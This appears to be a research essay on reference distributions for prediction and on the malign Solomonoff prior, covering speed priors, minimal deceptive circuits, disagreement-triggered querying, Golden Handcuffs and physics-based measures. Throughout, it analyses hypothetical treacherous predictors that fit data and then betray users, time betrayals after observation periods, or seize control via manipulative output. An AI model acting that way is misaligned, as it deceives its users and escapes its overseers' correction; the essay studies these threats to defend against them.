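Unlike the Solomonoff prior, speed priors are computable, but the best known methods take exponential time for *S* and doubly exponential time for *S*′. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If *S*′ were, a polynomial-time program could always print the symbol to which *S*′ gave the lower probability. A predictor using *S*′ would then be wrong every time, but the loss bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence.

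The discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* produced a cruder prior, which gives equal weight to all *N*-bit programs that run for at most *T* steps. Equal weights still favour simple programs. If a program reads only its first 100 bits, the remaining bits can be anything, so 2^(*N*−100) of the 2^*N* programs behave identically and together hold 2^-100 of the weight. The predictor's regret relative to that program is at most 100 bits if the program finishes within *T* steps. Computing the forecasts by brute force requires running 2^*N* programs, which for *N* = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

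Somebody also has to choose *N* and *T*. Filan and colleagues raise this objection to a similar scheme by Vladimir Vovk. Unlike *S*′, Vovk's scheme needs a polynomial time limit fixed in advance, so it cannot predict sources slightly too slow for that limit.

### Hypotheses that are too slow to count

Any realistic limit on running time would rule out a faithful simulation of our universe, so the true laws of physics would not be among the hypotheses. The speed prior seems less severe because its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. For a universe with classical rules, such as the Game of Life, the penalty for running 10^120 steps is about 399 bits.

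But our universe obeys quantum mechanics. The best known exact methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer generally take time exponential in the number of particles. Each extra particle therefore adds about a bit or more to the penalty on computation time, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. So the penalty could remove the direct simulation of our physics while adding only a few hundred bits to a malign hypothesis set in a simple classical universe. The simulators there could not simulate our physics exactly either, so they would need a fast way to predict our data, but they could use their intelligence to look for one.

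The person who proposed the hard limit sees no problem with shortcuts, since most science outside particle physics consists of finding good approximations. A critic replied that when scientists compare theories, such as evolution and its rivals, they consider how complex each theory is and ignore the approximations people use to work out its consequences.

The critic's point matters more for a reference distribution than for a practical predictor. A shortcut gets its weight by fitting existing data. There is no particular reason to expect its predictions to agree with the laws of physics in situations unlike any in the data, and those are the situations in which people need a definition of the right answer.

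Consider again the document that opens with the factors of RSA-2048. Under *S*′, finding the primes by trial division now carries a penalty of about 1,000 bits, because it takes around 2^1,000 steps. Storing one of the primes adds the same penalty. The hypothesis that somebody leaked the factors also becomes less probable, because a fast model of the world does not simulate the moment when the challenge's creators generated the primes, and so has to store or compute them like any other hypothesis. Since both hypotheses incur the same penalty, the odds between a human leak and a stray program still depend on the choice of reference machine.

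### Efficient predictors inside the predictor

A hypothesis that runs faster can still be malign. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor imagines people asking a predictor what a person in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. Aliens might build "zoo" planets, real copies of Earth on which they secretly steer what the person says. A speed prior ought to penalise the zoo hypothesis because it involves computing a large surrounding universe as well as the room.

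Taylor doubts that this would work, because the hypothesis could reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo instead of simulating the surrounding universe. A program that reasons this way could be both short and fast. A commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they want the person to say, and could not see why an Earth under alien control should ever get more weight than an ordinary one. Nobody has written such a program, so its length and speed are unknown, but people often predict one another's choices without simulating a brain.

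In a similar dispute, the critic worried that an efficient reasoner with its own aims might win under the hard limit. The proposer answered that an induction algorithm that ends up running program *P* is hardly ever a shorter way of writing *P*. The critic replied that the description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than that of an induction algorithm.

Each of them is right in some cases, depending on whether the inner predictor's prior saves more bits than the predictor takes to write down. Suppose an inner predictor takes 10,000 bits to write down and starts with its own prior over worlds. Its total loss is those 10,000 bits plus whatever it loses while learning about our world. If its prior is the same as the outer one, it loses as much while learning as the outer predictor would, so it does worse by 10,000 bits. But if our world takes a million bits to describe under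 the outer prior and only 900,000 under the inner one, the inner predictor does better by 90,000 bits. An arbitrary reference machine leaves plenty of room for that kind of improvement.

A stricter way to penalise computation is to choose the smallest Boolean circuit that performs the task. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, so repeating an operation a million times requires a million copies of its gates. The circuit's size therefore reflects running time as well as the length of the instructions. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could still contain an agent with its own aims.

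*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) argues that the smallest circuit that solves a task could be deceptive for some tasks. In one such task, the circuit receives a description of an environment and has to act well in it. If there are too many environments to store a ready-made policy for each, the smallest circuit may have to search for a good policy while it runs. The search may then find a policy that pursues some other goal and behaves well only because good behaviour currently serves that goal. The argument holds only if no compact set of ready-made policies would be enough and the search tends to find deceptive policies. It refutes the claim that the smallest circuit is always safe, but does not show that the smallest circuit for an ordinary prediction task would be deceptive.

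### Building the predictor's place into the prior

Wyeth attributes the problem to the Solomonoff prior not assuming that its data come from something that thinks. This suggests another repair. One could first choose a world according to its description length, then choose a place in it to read the data from, considering only places where something is making predictions. Wyeth does not write down such a prior, but the earlier ledger gives a rough idea of its effect.

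The intended hypothesis took 100 bits in that ledger, 60 of them for the locator. Suppose 30 of those 60 encode the fact that the sensor belongs to a predictor and the other 30 identify which predictor. The new rule makes the first 30 unnecessary, so the whole hypothesis now takes 70 bits. The malign hypothesis took 90 bits and read its data from a channel that the agents control. The new rule excludes it because nothing at that channel is making predictions.

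The agents can get around the rule by building predictors and feeding them the copied data. If nearly all the predictors in their universe are fed this way, the malign hypothesis no longer needs the 25 bits for the channel. It then takes 65 bits: 15 for laws, 10 for initial conditions, 10 for agents who take up the scheme and 30 for the choice of target. Its lead over the intended hypothesis falls from 10 bits to 5, and its odds from 1,024 to 1 down to 32 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the repair helps both hypotheses whenever simulators have the resources to build predictors.

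Taylor reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. She considers what she calls a naturalised inductor, a predictor that takes into account its own place in the world. (Formalising one also requires a method, such as the reflective oracles described later, for reasoning about worlds that contain predictors like itself.) If aliens guess the data that people will give their inductor, they can build many inductors, give them the same data, then show them a manipulative message. Most inductors that have seen those data will then belong to the aliens, so an inductor that cannot tell which one it is should predict the message. Excluding simulations would not help, because the aliens could use zoo planets instead.

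Taylor also considers weighting by importance, as Matolcsi does, but she would build the weighting into the prior, so that an inductor's weight depends on how much of the universe its users' decisions affect. Somebody would then have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the inductor had learned anything. If this measure of importance overrated a worthless region of space, the aliens could regain their weight by giving their zoo planets control of that region. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the measure right.

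A commenter under Taylor's post suggests shortening the honest locator with a prior that lets hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code, and to models of physics, while adding almost nothing to their length. "Find the place where this code is running" would then be a very short instruction. The commenter does not claim that this would defeat the simulators, who might be running the same code. The aim is only to give the intended hypothesis roughly the same weight as the malign ones, so that a second safeguard can deal with the remaining uncertainty.

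Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) goes further and tries to do without a locator. An ordinary hypothesis has to predict a stream of observations, so it needs a rule for extracting that stream from the physical world. In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world together with the results of computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations that world runs. The agent knows its own source code and treats an observation as evidence that the world runs this code with that observation as input. The hypothesis therefore doesn't have to specify anything beyond the laws and initial conditions. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because a hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions, in which case the agent prepares for the worst one.

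In the ledger, the intended hypothesis would then take only 40 bits. A simulators' universe would not need a locator either, but it would have to run this particular agent's code. Specifying its laws, initial conditions and willing agents takes 35 bits. If the simulators pick one target out of a billion, that choice adds 30 bits, for a total of 65, and the intended hypothesis is 25 bits shorter. If they can run all billion, the choice adds no bits and the malign hypothesis is 5 bits shorter. Running a trillion copies of one target doesn't help them, because under the theory it matters only whether a world runs a computation, not how often.

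This improves on the Solomonoff prior, but it does not remove simulators from a simple universe who can run every likely target. Many people also find it hard to accept the theory's restriction that an agent cannot prefer that a computation not run, even one that amounts to suffering. And because the theory describes how an agent should choose actions, it does not directly provide a probability for the next symbol, which a reference distribution must do.

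### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

The second safeguard can be a rule for when to withhold a prediction. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives such a rule for a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a person, and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

1. Give every model of the demonstrator a starting weight, and update the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.
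2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

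Suppose the program keeps two models. One gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, and the other gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The program takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

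Suppose the data have ruled out everything except the malign hypothesis with weight 2^-90 and the intended one with weight 2^-100. The intended hypothesis then has 1/1,025 of the total weight. If α is 0.0001, the program keeps both. They agree on every forecast until the betrayal, so the program asks nothing before then. At the betrayal, each gives probability 1 to an outcome that the other considers impossible. Both minimums are zero, so the program is certain to ask, and the answer eliminates the malign hypothesis before it has influenced anything. If α is 0.01, however, the program has already discarded the intended hypothesis and uses the malign one's forecast at the betrayal.

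The protection therefore depends on α being small enough. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is on the list with some starting weight *w*, and prove that the program keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*, but nobody knows *w*, and they have no general method for estimating it. They also acknowledge that a computational model of a real demonstrator will never be exactly right.

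A small α means more questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and *A* is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

*A* × α^-3 × (24/*w* + 12).

Because this sum is finite, the program must ask less and less often. But the limit can be enormous, about 10^131 when *w* is 2^-100, α is 2^-110 and there are two possible actions. The number of questions could be larger still, because a 1 per cent chance of asking adds only a millionth to the sum.

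The bound seems very loose. Cohen and colleagues tested the program in an invented travel agency, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the employee it was imitating, and α was 10^-14. If the models started with equal weights, the bound was about 2 × 10^50. In 20 runs of roughly 12,000 requests each, the program asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client left. However, the test included no malign models.

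One way to reduce the burden is to observe for a long period first and use the resulting weights as the new starting weights. This works well if most wrong models make early mistakes. Cohen and colleagues describe a bad case in which one wrong model fails at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so the true model gains weight very slowly. Malign hypotheses with different dates of betrayal fit this pattern, and all of those dates could fall after the observation period.

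The simulators also keep some influence, since they can make the program query the demonstrator when they choose. This is a nuisance if the demonstrator can answer. If nobody can, the predictor gives no forecast. That may be the safest behaviour for a machine, but it leaves the reference distribution undefined in the cases it was supposed to cover.

In a related result, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) uses strange hypotheses to make an agent cautious. The agent maximises reward under a universal mixture and can hand control to a trusted mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. The mixture always includes hypotheses in which a simple event that has never happened before brings −*L* from then on, so after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything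 new and a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also act at random moments, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event that takes *k* bits to describe if *L* is at least 2^(*k*+*C*), where *C* is a constant. The expected number of safety interventions grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*, a great improvement on the previous bound. If *w* is 2^-100, *L* is 1,000 and the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, the expected number is at most 7 million. But covering all events that take up to 50 bits to describe requires an *L* of at least 2^50, even if *C* is ignored, and this raises the limit to about 8 × 10^18.

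The proof covers all hypotheses, including malign ones, without having to identify which are malign. It assumes that the mentors are safe, and the agent is incomputable. The agent's restraint blocks beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, and the agent might build a successor that lacks this restraint. The result applies to agents that seek reward, so it does not determine what a pure predictor should forecast.

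### Whether trained networks inherit the problem

These arguments apply to a trained neural network only if it resembles a universal predictor in the relevant way. Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove such a resemblance in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. For any text, they construct a program from a language model, a compressed version of the text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing it. They compress the text using the model's own predictions, so when training lowers the model's loss, the compressed text gets shorter and the program gets more weight.

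The model would be by far the longest part of the program. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take 16 trillion bits. Wan and Mei avoid counting these bits by building the trained model into the reference machine. They then show that, for any text, the total weight of their programs is no greater than the text's Solomonoff prior, and that forecasts derived from these totals approximately match the model's.

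This proves much less than the title suggests. The two sets of forecasts match because of the compression method, and they would match for an untrained network too. The proof shows only that the total lies below the Solomonoff prior and rises as the loss falls, not that it comes close to the prior. Wan and Mei also found that language models classified texts better when the prompt contained examples on which the model had been less confident. This is useful, but many theories of learning would predict it.

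The proof is an instance of the problem Sterkenburg identified, which is that any computable method counts as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior on a suitably chosen machine. He adds that every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning code lengths, so every predictor favours "simplicity" in some sense. No computable predictor is universal, so every computable approximation loses the universality that makes the Solomonoff prior special.

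Sterkenburg discusses a more informative study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), in which Chris Mingard and colleagues randomly set the parameters of small networks and recorded which functions the networks computed. Functions with short descriptions came up much more often than complicated ones. The researchers measured description length with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated passages. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important but that calling this measure a stand-in for the Solomonoff prior adds nothing useful. The practical question is which kinds of data suit this bias.

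A search for repeated passages cannot run a program, so a prior based on it contains no hypotheses that simulate civilisations. For networks to inherit the problem of malign hypotheses, they would have to be able to carry out long computations as well as prefer simple functions.

Taylor notes that a sufficiently large convolutional network, which applies the same small set of parameters at every position in an image, could simulate the Game of Life. Christiano thought that networks that never reuse their parameters are probably benign. Each step of a computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so a long simulation would need many parameters, just as it needs many gates in a Boolean circuit. Modern language models do reuse parameters, at every position in a text and again for every word they generate.

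The rule of asking when models disagree is also hard to transfer to neural networks. It requires a weighted list of hypotheses, but training produces a single network. One could train several networks and compare them, but networks trained the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that one of them is right.

Another suggestion is to train a network on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior and reward it for declining to answer when it is unsure. A malign predictor would learn nothing about the real world from this training, so it could not plan an attack there. Sceptics doubt that such a network would be competitive without further training on real text. That text would give a malign predictor clues about when to misbehave, such as whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048.

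## Using physics as the reference

A physical reference starts from the world that produced the data, whereas the repairs so far start from a list of programs and try to stop the wrong ones from gaining weight. The simplest such reference is what actually happens. The best predictor is then the one with the lowest loss on the cases it encounters, and this standard doesn't require choosing a prior.

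### Judging a predictor by the cases it meets

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues for this standard in reply to Evan Hubinger. Hubinger calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. Inner alignment is the separate question of whether training produces a model that keeps doing what the loss function rewards. Hubinger argued that optimal prediction means Bayesian inference on the universal prior. Since that prior is probably malign, he concluded that some proposals that rely on prediction would fail even if training worked perfectly. One was STEM AI, a system that deals only with scientific and technical questions. He thought a scheme for training an AI to imitate a person was probably fine.

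Finnveden replies that imitating a person means predicting what the person will do and then doing it, so either both proposals should work or neither should. He then considers Hubinger's definition of "optimal", given in a footnote, which requires a model to have the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions in chemistry. Only one of the 2^1,000 possible sets of answers is entirely correct. Agents inside the model who wanted to steer the chemists would have to change at least one answer, and the model would then not be optimal. So even if almost all universal priors are malign, the one that does best on the real cases is not.

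This doesn't help anyone recognise an optimal model, since malign agents can predict well until people rely on them. Finnveden therefore classes malign priors as an inner alignment problem, a fault in the learner rather than the target, alongside the worry that ordinary training might find a network with aims of its own. In both cases, the learner's biases favour agents that fit the training data in order to survive and then betray their users once the data change.

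Rohin Shah agreed in the comments, where he also made the suggestion mentioned earlier to define optimal performance by the limit of infinite data. Malign agents have no influence in that limit, but people worry that they might take over after a finite amount of data, in which case the limit would never matter.

### Whether the target assumes too much

Another commenter found it unsatisfying to call prediction safe by definition. They argued that nobody can tell from the inside whether they are in a simulation, so an AI that acts as if it isn't in one must be assuming it isn't. The commenter saw this as a defect, since they thought AIs generally shouldn't be made to assume things that might be false.

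Finnveden answered by distinguishing two targets. One is to predict the next data point according to how often it follows the existing data anywhere in the multiverse. He expects any AI built for that target to be misaligned, even if it only imitates people, unless it has access to unlimited data. The other is to predict according to how often the data point follows the existing data on Earth, assuming that we are not simulated, and he thinks people could probably build aligned systems that way. An AI built for the second target could still assign some probability to being in a simulation. Finnveden thinks there is a decent probability that he is in one, so a perfect imitation of him would do the same.

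The commenter accepted the terminology but still thought Hubinger's footnote excludes malign priors only if the real world isn't a simulation. Finnveden replied that if simulators run our world, they decide what happens in it, and a predictor that foresees their interventions is accurate. This seems right for a standard based on actual outcomes. Simulators can corrupt such a standard only if a predictor in an unsimulated world wrongly expects them to interfere.

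Shah had a different reservation, that if the loss function rewards "the best possible science", the literal optimum is to take over the world's computers and laboratories. Finnveden thinks this depends on how one adds up the loss. In his example, researchers will read whatever GPT-3 writes, and some string would drive them mad and make them hand over control of the world. A model that minimises total loss over all of history might print that string, because it could then give itself easy questions forever. If the model is instead judged on whether it predicts each word correctly, printing the string is a mistake unless the string really comes next.

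He believes that ordinary training selects for the second kind of behaviour. Suppose that predicting a certain label always brings a small penalty, followed by ten easy questions. Each time the network predicts that label, training makes it less likely to do so again, and the easy questions don't change this in the long run. Shah thought this was probably right for the plainest form of training, but that the network could learn the opposite if researchers also adjust the training settings to improve overall results. Either way, we should define a right prediction by the case-by-case standard, because a predictor that can influence which questions come up can improve its total without predicting anything better.

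A third commenter doubted that the argument achieves much. A predictor that matches the distribution of cases the model will really meet is probably harmless, but nobody knows that distribution in advance. Anyone who could predict the future cases well enough could penalise a model for treachery before it happened. So calling malign priors an inner alignment problem doesn't make the problem any easier, since predicting well *is* the inner alignment problem. Finnveden said that he was mostly clarifying terms.

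A more basic limitation of the standard as a reference distribution is that it is undefined for openings that nobody ever continues. Using physics to settle those cases requires including worlds other than the actual one.

### Weighting the futures

Quantum mechanics provides such worlds, with weights attached. It gives each possible outcome of an event a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule says that the probability of the outcome is the square of the amplitude's size. If two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. On some interpretations, these are the chances of the one outcome that will occur. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur in separate branches of reality, and the squares are the weights of the branches. Finnveden's construction works with either view:

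1. Choose a moment in the past, such as the formation of the Earth about 4 billion years ago or the creation of the internet about 40 years ago.
2. Take every future that could follow from the state of the world at that moment, with quantum events as the only source of chance, and weight each by the Born rule.
3. Discard every future that does not contain, in the year 2020, a model with GPT-3's architecture that somebody trained on GPT-3's training data.
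4. In each future that remains, find the text that the researchers held back and did not use for training.
5. Average over all this unseen text, using the weights from step 2.

Let *w*(*b*) be the weight of a remaining future *b*, let *f*(*b*, *x*) be the share of its unseen documents that open with *x*, and let *f*(*b*, *xy*) be the share that open with *x* and continue with *y*. The right probability for *y* after *x* is then

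*p*(*y* | *x*) = sum of *w*(*b*) *f*(*b*, *xy*) / sum of *w*(*b*) *f*(*b*, *x*),

where both sums run over all the remaining futures. GPT-3's training data mention so many details of our world that any future with identical data has to resemble ours closely. Small things will differ, so the unseen text should be varied without being outlandish. Finnveden thinks the definition is mostly clear and gives sensible results.

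Its accuracy guarantee is stronger than that of the Solomonoff prior. If the unseen text in our world counts as a random draw from this measure, no predictor has a lower expected logarithmic loss than the measure itself. A rival could do better by luck, but for any rival chosen in advance, the chance that it beats the measure by *k* bits or more is at most 2^-*k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits. The bound has no term for program length, because no data is needed to identify the true source. Like the earlier bounds, it gives little assurance about predictions that follow a very rare opening.

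Finnveden notes that somebody must also decide how to count futures in which researchers trained the model several times or held back more text. He doubts that this matters. It probably doesn't for common openings, but it can for rare ones. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the weight belongs to futures that each hold back a million documents, one of which has the opening and continues with *A*. The remaining 0.1 per cent belongs to futures that each hold back a billion documents, of which 1,000 have the opening and continue with *B*. The formula above averages the shares of held-back documents across futures, so *A* gets a probability of 99.9 per cent. If every document counted equally instead, *A* and *B* would each get about 50 per cent.

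### Why the year is fixed

Step 3 specifies 2020 to exclude simulations. Without a date, the definition would include futures in which humanity's descendants simulate their ancestors, and a faithful simulation of our time would contain researchers training GPT-3 on the same data. If there were 1,000 such simulations for each original and all of them counted, the people running them would control the unseen text in 99.9 per cent of cases. A simulated 2020 doesn't satisfy the condition, because the computer runs it at a later date.

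The date doesn't exclude simulators who were already at work by 2020. If the starting moment is the formation of the Earth, some futures may contain a civilisation elsewhere that had billions of years to develop. It would still have needed to reproduce GPT-3's exact training data by 2020, so its share of the weight looks very small. A starting moment 40 years ago leaves far less time. These simulators also lose their main advantage under the Solomonoff prior, which was living in a universe with a short description, because all the futures here follow the same laws from the same starting state.

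If our world is a simulation, that fact is part of the starting state and holds in every future. This fits Finnveden's aim that a predictor should know as a fixed fact whether it is in a simulation, instead of spreading its probability over both possibilities.

### Known macrostates and unknown microstates

Finnveden is wary of how contrived the construction is. People would want some way to define what could have happened even if quantum mechanics had not offered one, so he sketches an alternative that doesn't need branching. A macrostate describes the world at the scale people notice, such as where everybody is, what they are saying and what the weather is like. A microstate gives the position and state of every elementary particle, and each macrostate fits an enormous number of microstates. In his alternative, we know the macrostate at the start of some year but not the microstate. Tiny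 differences between the possible microstates grow, as they do in weather, and eventually produce different conversations and different documents. The reference distribution is the spread of those documents.

Finnveden expects the results to match the quantum version but finds the line between macrostates and microstates much vaguer. Where the line falls can matter a great deal. Suppose a forgotten hard drive holds the factors of RSA-2048. If the pattern on the drive is part of the macrostate, the factors are there in every version of the world, and somebody may leak them. If the pattern is part of the unknown microstate and every pattern is equally likely, the drive almost certainly contains noise, and the chance that it holds the right primes is below 2^-1,000. Human memories raise the same problem, since a list of where people are and what they are saying doesn't include what they remember.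 Treating the microstates as equally likely also needs a justification, whereas the Born rule supplies the weights in the quantum version.

### Choosing the moment and computing the weights

The quantum version doesn't fix a starting moment, and the choice affects how much the reference differs from the actual world. If the start is one second before the researchers finish collecting text, almost nothing has time to vary, so the unseen text is nearly the same in every future. A rare opening to a text can then occur only through a freak event such as a storage fault. If the start is 4 billion years ago, far more can vary, and an ordinary author could have written an odd opening. But the futures then also include worlds whose unrecorded history differs from ours in ways nobody could check. Finnveden gives the origins of the Earth and the internet as example starting points, but no rule for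 choosing between them.

Nobody could calculate the weights for either date. They depend on the full state of the world at the starting moment, which nobody has recorded, and simulating it forward exactly would take far too much computation. One commenter added that the construction requires a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have. The commenter also said that the measure is probably accurate enough to bring back the problem of forecasts that affect their own outcomes.

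Unlike the Solomonoff prior, the quantum measure is out of reach because we lack facts and computing power. A definition can refer to the true laws of physics without stating them, so our ignorance of quantum gravity doesn't make the definition meaningless. But that ignorance does prevent anyone from testing a predictor against the measure. A researcher who wanted to know what the measure implies about an unusual document would have to guess, using human judgement about which worlds are likely.

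### The physical answer to RSA-2048

We can apply this measure to the document with the factors of RSA-2048, assuming that GPT-3's training data contain the number but not its factors. Every remaining future then contains the same number, and the document can appear only in futures where someone or something had the factors by 2020.

Using physics as the reference rules out the short program that finds the primes by trial division, because something in the physical world would have to carry out the divisions. If every atom in the observable universe had tried 10^24 divisors a second since the Big Bang, they would have tried fewer than 2^410 of the roughly 2^1,000 candidates. In some futures, a random number generator produces the primes by chance, but the combined weight of these futures is also tiny. A leak with a probability of 2^-60 would be 2^940 times as likely as a coincidence with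 a probability of 2^-1,000.

The author is therefore almost certainly a person or a human-built machine with access to a leak or a secret factoring method. This conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine, which is a clear improvement on the Solomonoff prior.

The relative weights of a leak and a secret method are harder to judge, and they may also depend on the starting moment. Suppose the people who set the challenge destroyed every copy of the primes on a certain day. If the starting moment is after that day, no copy is left to leak, and a secret method becomes the leading explanation. If it is earlier, some futures contain a person who kept a copy. The definition doesn't specify which starting moment is right, even though the second line of the document could depend on it.

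The opening may also select worlds unlike ours in other respects. If the leading explanation is that an intelligence service had broken RSA by 2020, the rest of the document comes from a world where that happened. If the next line is a question about whether online banking is safe, the right continuation is what such an author would write in that world, even if the user lives in one where RSA is secure. Similarly, because the year is fixed, somebody who types the primes in 2040, after an ordinary public announcement, would get a continuation suited to a secret from 2020. Selecting strange worlds seems a serious fault if people want advice about their own world, but harmless if they want to know what kind of source would have produced the text.

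### Paying for the laws and the locator

The quantum measure takes the laws of physics and the starting state from our own world. A more ambitious approach assigns probabilities to whole worlds, including their laws. *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure* (Finney, 2005) attributes the basic idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Each universe that a computer could generate gets a weight of roughly 2^-*n*, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Max Tegmark's theory, in which the possible universes are mathematical structures, may allow similar weights.

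Weighting universes is not enough to make a prediction, because an observer needs to know what to expect at a particular place and time, and a universe may contain many observers or none. Giving each observer the full weight of their universe causes a problem. A very short program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, and it eventually prints a number that encodes everything in a given person's mind at this moment. If that person received the program's full weight, everybody should conclude that they are probably part of a counting program.

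Finney adopts a solution by Wei Dai. A second program takes the universe as its input and prints the observer's experience. If this program takes *m* bits, the universe contributes

2^-(*n* + *m*)

to the weight of that experience. The second program is a locator in the sense used earlier, together with the rules for reading a brain. For the counting program, it would have to contain a complete description of the experience, so *m* would be enormous and the contribution negligible. The same reasoning disposes of a crystal in which some selection of vibrating atoms happens to match the firing of somebody's neurons. To make the selection, the locator would have to store the pattern that it was supposed to find.

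The locator can easily take more bits than the laws. Suppose a program for our universe takes 200 bits. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^83 litres, and a brain occupies a little over one, so picking out a brain-sized region takes about 278 bits. Picking out one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. That makes 337 bits for the locator and 537 in total, not counting the rules for reading neurons. Finney estimates about 300 bits to find the brain and fewer than 1,000 for the whole second program. Storing the experience directly would take at least gigabytes, so a real universe with a locator is a far better explanation than a program with the experience built in.

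A universe with more complicated laws can get more weight than one with simpler laws if observers are easier to find in it. Suppose the laws of a much smaller universe take 260 bits to specify, more than ours, but finding the same experience in it takes only 100 bits. Its total is 360 bits, so it contributes 2^177 times as much weight as ours.

The estimate also ignores the many-worlds interpretation, under which the locator must also specify the right branch. Finney guesses that a given experience then occupies about one part in 2^(2^100) of the whole, which corresponds to a locator of 2^100 bits, or about 10^30. That is far longer than a direct record of the experience, so the physical universe would contribute almost nothing. He considers rejecting many-worlds or adding a random number generator to the program, but likes neither option. He hopes that some structure among the branches will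 make observers easier to find. One participant in the discussion under *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* hoped that the Born rule would follow from counting the ways to specify an observer's experience.

Finnveden's measure avoids this problem. Nearly all futures that follow from his starting moment lack the required training data, but he discards them, and their number doesn't affect the comparison among the rest. He also takes the Born rule as given instead of trying to derive it.

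### The universal distribution applied to observers

This way of weighting experiences is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" (another term for the Solomonoff prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer moment as a stretch of conscious experience too brief to contain any noticeable change. The assumption is that you should think of your present moment as randomly selected from all observer moments, weighted by the universal distribution.

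UDASSA still depends on the choice of reference machine, and it has some odd consequences. An experience that occurs twice, even as an exact copy, has more weight than one that occurs once. Large and slow brains also have more weight because they are easier to locate. A brain with eight times the volume takes about 3 fewer bits to locate, so it has about eight times the weight. Finney tentatively accepts these results, but he notes that moving one's mind onto a small, fast computer would reduce its weight so much that it would be like taking a large risk of death.

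Identical observers can receive unequal weights for even less obvious reasons. Suppose a million identical people wake in numbered rooms, and the shortest locator uses the room numbers. The person in room 1 then gets much more weight than the person in room 837,412, although they have the same evidence. The shortest locator might use something other than the numbers, but nobody knows what it would use or who would get more weight as a result.

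UDASSA's weights on moments also don't determine what a person should expect next. If somebody copies a person and later copies the copy, UDASSA gives a weight to each moment of each of the three, but not a probability that the original will become any one of them. One could avoid this problem by weighting strings of observations instead of single moments and comparing the strings that continue the data so far, but that would be the Solomonoff prior again.

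Dai came to oppose the theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he describes a bet whose winnings go to the person's survivors. Answering "no" would provide for them in nine times as many universes as answering "yes". But the universes where "yes" wins contain so many copies of the person that UDASSA assigns a probability of 0.91 to being in one of them. Dai would still answer "no", because the number of copies makes no difference to the survivors. So a distribution over observers can be the wrong guide even for someone who accepts its probabilities, if they care about how things turn out in each world.

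Another of Dai's objections concerns physics that no computer could reproduce. An example is a halting oracle, a device that could determine whether any given program will ever stop. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, acknowledges that his theory gives such devices a probability of zero, which seems justified only if we are certain that they can't exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worries that somebody might build the theory into an AI, which could then never accept that anything incomputable exists, whatever it observed. Finnveden's measure is safer here, provided that it refers to the true laws of physics, because the reference would then allow halting oracles if our world did.

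### Where simulators regain their influence

Priors over whole physical worlds sound more realistic than priors over arbitrary programs, but they still include worlds with simulators. Finney says that the weight of an experience is the sum of the contributions from every universe that contains it, including universes where the person is in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix*. He hoped the theory would show how much of our reality is an illusion.

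Suppose that our universe contributes 2^-537 to an experience, as in the example above, and that the laws of another universe take only 150 bits to specify. Its inhabitants fill a billionth of its space and time with simulated copies of the experience, so locating one takes about 30 bits. The chance that they would choose this experience rather than another adds, say, 100 bits. The total is 280 bits, so the simulated copies outweigh the original by a factor of 2^257. These figures are invented, and a sceptic could replace the 100 bits with a much larger number, but nothing in the theory prevents the copies from outweighing the original. The theory gives more weight to an experience when the laws are simple, the location is easy to specify and there are many copies, so the argument about simulators in another universe from *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* applies here too.

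Finnveden also mentions the "true" prior from which our universe was drawn, if that idea is coherent. He expects it to be malign for the usual reasons. Even if each universe had a true probability, restricting attention to the universes that contain our data would still leave weight on every simulation of us.

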